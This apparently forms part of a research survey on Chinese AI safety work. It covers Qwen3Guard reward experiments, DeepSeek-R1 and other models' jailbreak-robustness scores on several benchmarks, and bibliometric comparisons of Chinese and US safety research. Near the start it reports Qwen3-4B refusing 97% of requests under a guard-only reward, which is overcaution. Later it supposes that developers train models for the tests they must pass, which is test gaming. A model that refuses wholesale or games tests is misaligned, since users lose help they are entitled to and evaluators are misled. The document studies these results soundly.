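The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B. When the team rewarded the model only for answers that the guard classified as safe, a separate judge rated all its answers safe, but the model refused 97% of requests in a test made up mostly of harmful prompts. A second version of the reward also favoured helpful answers and penalised refusals. With this version, the model refused only 5% of requests, and the same judge still rated 98% of its answers safe, though another judge rated only 87% safe. The training lowered the model's score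 on a hard science test in reasoning mode from 55.9% to 51.2%.

### Whether deployed models are safer

The link between research and a developer's own products is clearest at Alibaba, where the same team makes Qwen and its guard. But the published training experiment used a small model, and releasing a guard doesn't show that Alibaba's main services use it. The RealSafe-R1 weights are also available to anyone, but the method will only affect DeepSeek's own models if DeepSeek adopts it.

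In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The company says that a separate risk control system outside the model raises safety to a superior standard.

Built-in safety at that level offers little protection against some jailbreaks. In the STAIR team's two-attack test, where higher scores are safer, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.38, while Claude 3.5 scored 0.94. The weakness was therefore not unique to Chinese models in early 2025. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-4o is plausible on that test, although PandaGuard found GPT-4o much harder to attack than R1.

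*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing group behind PandaGuard, presents a broader framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, compares Chinese and US models more directly, with mixed results. Chinese models scored 94.7% to 99.7% on its refusal tasks, compared with 39.5% to 50.4% for US models. On adversarial robustness, however, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

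Every model answered nearly all the legitimate questions, so the Chinese models did not get their high refusal scores by refusing everything. But the refusal tasks in *ELBench* include region-specific harms as well as universal ones, so the gap may partly reflect different rules about content. The benchmark was also built for education, so its results are weak evidence about how the same models would handle a determined attempt to get help with hacking or weapons. The results also can't show which defences a developer used.

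Chinese developers may train for the tests they have to pass. That could explain the pattern, and it would fit the view in Graylin and colleagues' 2026 report that these developers treat safety mainly as compliance. Their models' refusal scores in ELBench are almost all above the 95% threshold in the official guidance, though this could be a coincidence, because ELBench's questions differ from the official ones. Still, JailBench's 2025 results on political questions showed a similar gap between plain requests and jailbreaks.

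## How much of the world's research comes from China

There appears to be no count of jailbreak papers by country, so China's share is uncertain. In counts of broader fields, China is second to the United States in AI safety, slightly ahead of it in AI and cybersecurity, and far ahead in AI research as a whole.

The closest thing to a direct count is *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026), from the University of Delhi. Singh and Gupta searched two large publication databases for articles that mention language models together with terms such as "jailbreak", "prompt injection" and "data leakage". They found 410, almost all from 2022 to 2025, but none of their six research questions concerns countries. Their search also left out papers that exist only as preprints (drafts posted online before peer review), which is a serious gap in a fast-moving field.

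### AI safety and cybersecurity

The most detailed national figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, so the figures stop just before the release of DeepSeek-R1.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, all articles | 6,772 (12%) | 11,829 (21%) |
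| AI safety, growth 2019–2024 | 365% | 66% |
| AI safety, top-cited articles | 916 (16%) | 1,643 (30%) |
| AI and cybersecurity, all articles | 10,367 (19%) | 9,444 (17%) |
| AI and cybersecurity, growth 2019–2024 | 332% | 118% |
| AI and cybersecurity, top-cited articles | 1,351 (24%) | 1,332 (24%) |

The top-cited rows cover the 10% of articles in each year with the most citations, as ETO's *Documentation* explains.

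Jailbreak papers should fall under ETO's AI safety category, because it includes research on adversarial inputs. But the category also covers research on biased training data, explanations of a model's decisions, and systems that fail on noisy data. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and trained a classifier to apply their definition to the rest, so all the totals are estimates.

The cybersecurity category is a worse match. It covers AI articles that ETO also assigns to cybersecurity, which would include research on using AI to detect malware as well as on attacking AI. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, ranks fourth among companies in ETO's cybersecurity figures, which suggests that much of this research has little to do with chatbots. China's narrow lead in this category is therefore weak evidence about jailbreak research.

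Tsinghua University ranks second in the world for AI safety articles, with 588 compared with Carnegie Mellon's 646. It ranks first for top-cited AI safety articles, with 145 compared with Carnegie Mellon's 126. In AI and cybersecurity, Tsinghua ranks fifth for all articles and first for top-cited ones. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, where the PandaGuard team is based, ranks third in AI safety and first in AI and cybersecurity.

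Chinese output grew much faster than US output, so a six-year total understates China's recent position. Over the six years, China produced 57 AI safety articles for every 100 from the United States. If each country had grown at a steady rate, the ratio would have risen from about 30 per 100 in 2019 to about 85 per 100 in 2024. Growth was less steady than that, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that the two countries were much closer by 2024 than their six-year shares of 12% and 21% imply.

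Changes between editions of the almanac are harder to interpret. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, gave the United States 30% of AI safety articles and China 12%. The American share fell to 21% in the later edition, but at least part of that fall must come from changes to ETO's data or methods. Thirty per cent of the earlier edition's 45,000 articles is about 13,500, more than the 11,829 American articles in the later period, even though American output was growing.

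### AI research as a whole

China's position is much stronger in AI research as a whole. Mainland China produced 35.9% of all AI publications in 2025, compared with 12.4% for the European Union and 12.0% for the United States, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025). In 2020, China and the United States were nearly level, at 20.6% and 18.5%. The 2025 figures are provisional because databases take time to add new papers.

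This 36% for AI research and ETO's 12% for safety research cover different years and use different counting rules, so they don't reliably show that China's share of safety research is a third of its share of AI research. Its share of safety research is probably smaller, though. ETO's earlier edition compared the fields under its own rules and also found Chinese authors less common in AI safety than in AI overall.

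China's rank also depends on which venues are counted. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered only language-model papers from 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. The United States ranked first throughout and China second. So China can lead in total AI publications while the United States leads at selective conferences, though part of the difference may come from comparing language-model papers with AI papers as a whole.

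### How counting rules change the answer

All these counts assign papers by where the authors work, not by their nationality. A Chinese citizen at Stanford counts towards the United States. When a paper has authors in several countries, researchers use three common rules:

- Under any-author counting, every country with at least one author gets a full paper. ETO uses this rule.
- Under first-author counting, the whole paper goes to the country of the first author.
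- Under fractional counting, each country gets a part of the paper in proportion to its authors. Hung uses this rule, so a paper with four American authors, one Chinese and one French adds 4/6 to the American total and 1/6 to each of the others.

Suppose a field consists of three papers. Paper A has two authors, both in China. Paper B has four authors, the first in China and the other three in the United States. Paper C has two authors, both in the United States.

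| Rule | China | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any author | 2 papers (67%) | 2 papers (67%) | 133% |
| First author | 2 papers (67%) | 1 paper (33%) | 100% |
| Fractional | 1.25 papers (42%) | 1.75 papers (58%) | 100% |

The same three papers produce a tie, a Chinese lead or an American lead, depending on the counting method. The any-author shares add up to more than 100% because paper B counts in full for both countries. Subtracting China's any-author share from 100% therefore doesn't give the rest of the world's share.

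Papers with no recorded affiliation can distort the shares even more. The database behind Hung's figures has affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications, and his shares cover only those. ETO seems to include papers without affiliations in the total, which lowers every country's share. Under any-author counting, the shares of all countries should add up to at least 100%, but the top ten in AI safety add up to only 57%. Japan, in tenth place, has 2%, so smaller countries are unlikely to make up the difference. If half of ETO's articles lacked a country, China's 12% would be 24% of the rest. The ratio between China and the United States is more reliable than either share if affiliations are missing about equally often for both.

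Both Hung and Xia's team count Hong Kong separately from mainland China. In the conference data it had risen to fourth place by 2024, so adding it to the mainland would raise the Chinese total noticeably. Xia's team also used a small language model to match institutions to countries, and it could easily misplace those with misleading names. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, for example, where some of the AdvChain researchers work, is on the mainland.

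ETO's figure for China's share is probably too low because it includes only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO has this limit partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. The number of articles this excludes is unknown. The effect may be small for jailbreak research, since every Chinese team whose defence or test suite appears in the earlier sections published in English, but those teams may not be representative.

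The choice between counting preprints and counting accepted papers is less obvious. A preprint count picks up new work quickly but includes papers that reviewers would reject. A count of accepted papers applies a common standard, but it misses work that nobody submitted and can record a paper a year after it first appeared. If researchers in one country submit more of their work to the big conferences than researchers elsewhere do, that country will have a larger share of accepted papers than of preprints.

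### Jailbreak papers at one conference

The large machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 12,249 papers in 2025, of which 744, or 6.1%, dealt with AI safety, according to a language model's 2026 classification of their titles and abstracts. Adversarial robustness and red teaming made up a quarter of the safety papers from 2019 to 2026. If that proportion held in 2025, about 190 of that year's papers were on these topics, though not all of them were about jailbreaks. The classification does not break the papers down by country.

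The USENIX Security Symposium's contents list (USENIX, 2025) gives authors' institutions, so its papers can be counted by country. Up to the Web Security session on the last day, seven paper titles contain "jailbreak" or a form of the word. Six of the papers concern language models and one concerns an image generator. If each paper is assigned to the country of its first author's institution, and Microsoft to the United States, mainland China has two papers, and Hong Kong, Singapore, Germany, the United States and the United Arab Emirates have one each.

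| Rule | Mainland China | Mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Any author | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The loosest counting rule gives China twice as many papers as the strictest. One of the seven papers has a first author in Singapore, but five of its eight authors work in mainland China. Fractional counting gives the mainland 1.7 papers, or 2.0 excluding two authors with no listed institution.

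Seven papers are far too few to support an estimate of China's share of the world's jailbreak research. ACL (2025), the main conference on language processing, accepted 1,700 papers for its main programme and another 1,392 for a second tier called Findings. A title search also misses relevant work. Two papers presented at the same USENIX symposium do not mention jailbreaks in their titles. One, by a team led from Zhejiang University, is about safety vulnerabilities in aligned models, and the other, by a team led from Northwestern University in the United States, is about weaknesses in how models refuse. The count does show that Chinese institutions contributed visibly to jailbreak research at a leading security conference, but a different conference could easily give a different ranking.

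### Citations as a measure of influence

A paper count gives a minor variation on an old attack the same weight as a widely used benchmark. Citations are the usual correction, and at first sight they favour the United States. American AI safety articles average 48.1 citations each, compared with 35.5 for Chinese ones, according to ETO.

Differences in article age could explain much of that gap. Older articles have had longer to collect citations, and because Chinese output grew so quickly, the average Chinese article is probably newer. ETO's top-cited group largely avoids this problem by comparing articles only with others from the same year. The group includes 13.5% of Chinese AI safety articles and 13.9% of American ones, so the United States has more top-cited articles mainly because it has more articles overall.

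Within the top-cited group, however, American articles average more citations than Chinese ones, 235 to 172. The gap between Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua is larger. Tsinghua has more top-cited articles, but they average 163 citations, while Carnegie Mellon's average 366. A few extremely popular papers can raise an average a great deal, so these gaps may reflect a handful of famous results more than the typical paper.

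For AI as a whole, Hung finds that China has recently held the largest share of both total output and highly cited work. He counts roughly the top quarter of papers by citations per year as highly cited, a lower threshold than ETO's. His data source labels these papers "high quality", but Hung calls them "high-impact" because the classification is based only on citation counts. He notes that citations also depend on a field's size and citation habits, the language of the work and how visible its authors already are.

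Citation counts can be misleading in jailbreak research. A defence paper may be cited often because later researchers keep breaking the defence, and a widely cited attack may no longer work on current models. Citations also don't show whether any developer adopted a method. It is too early to tell much about the lasting influence of the 2025 papers from their citation counts.
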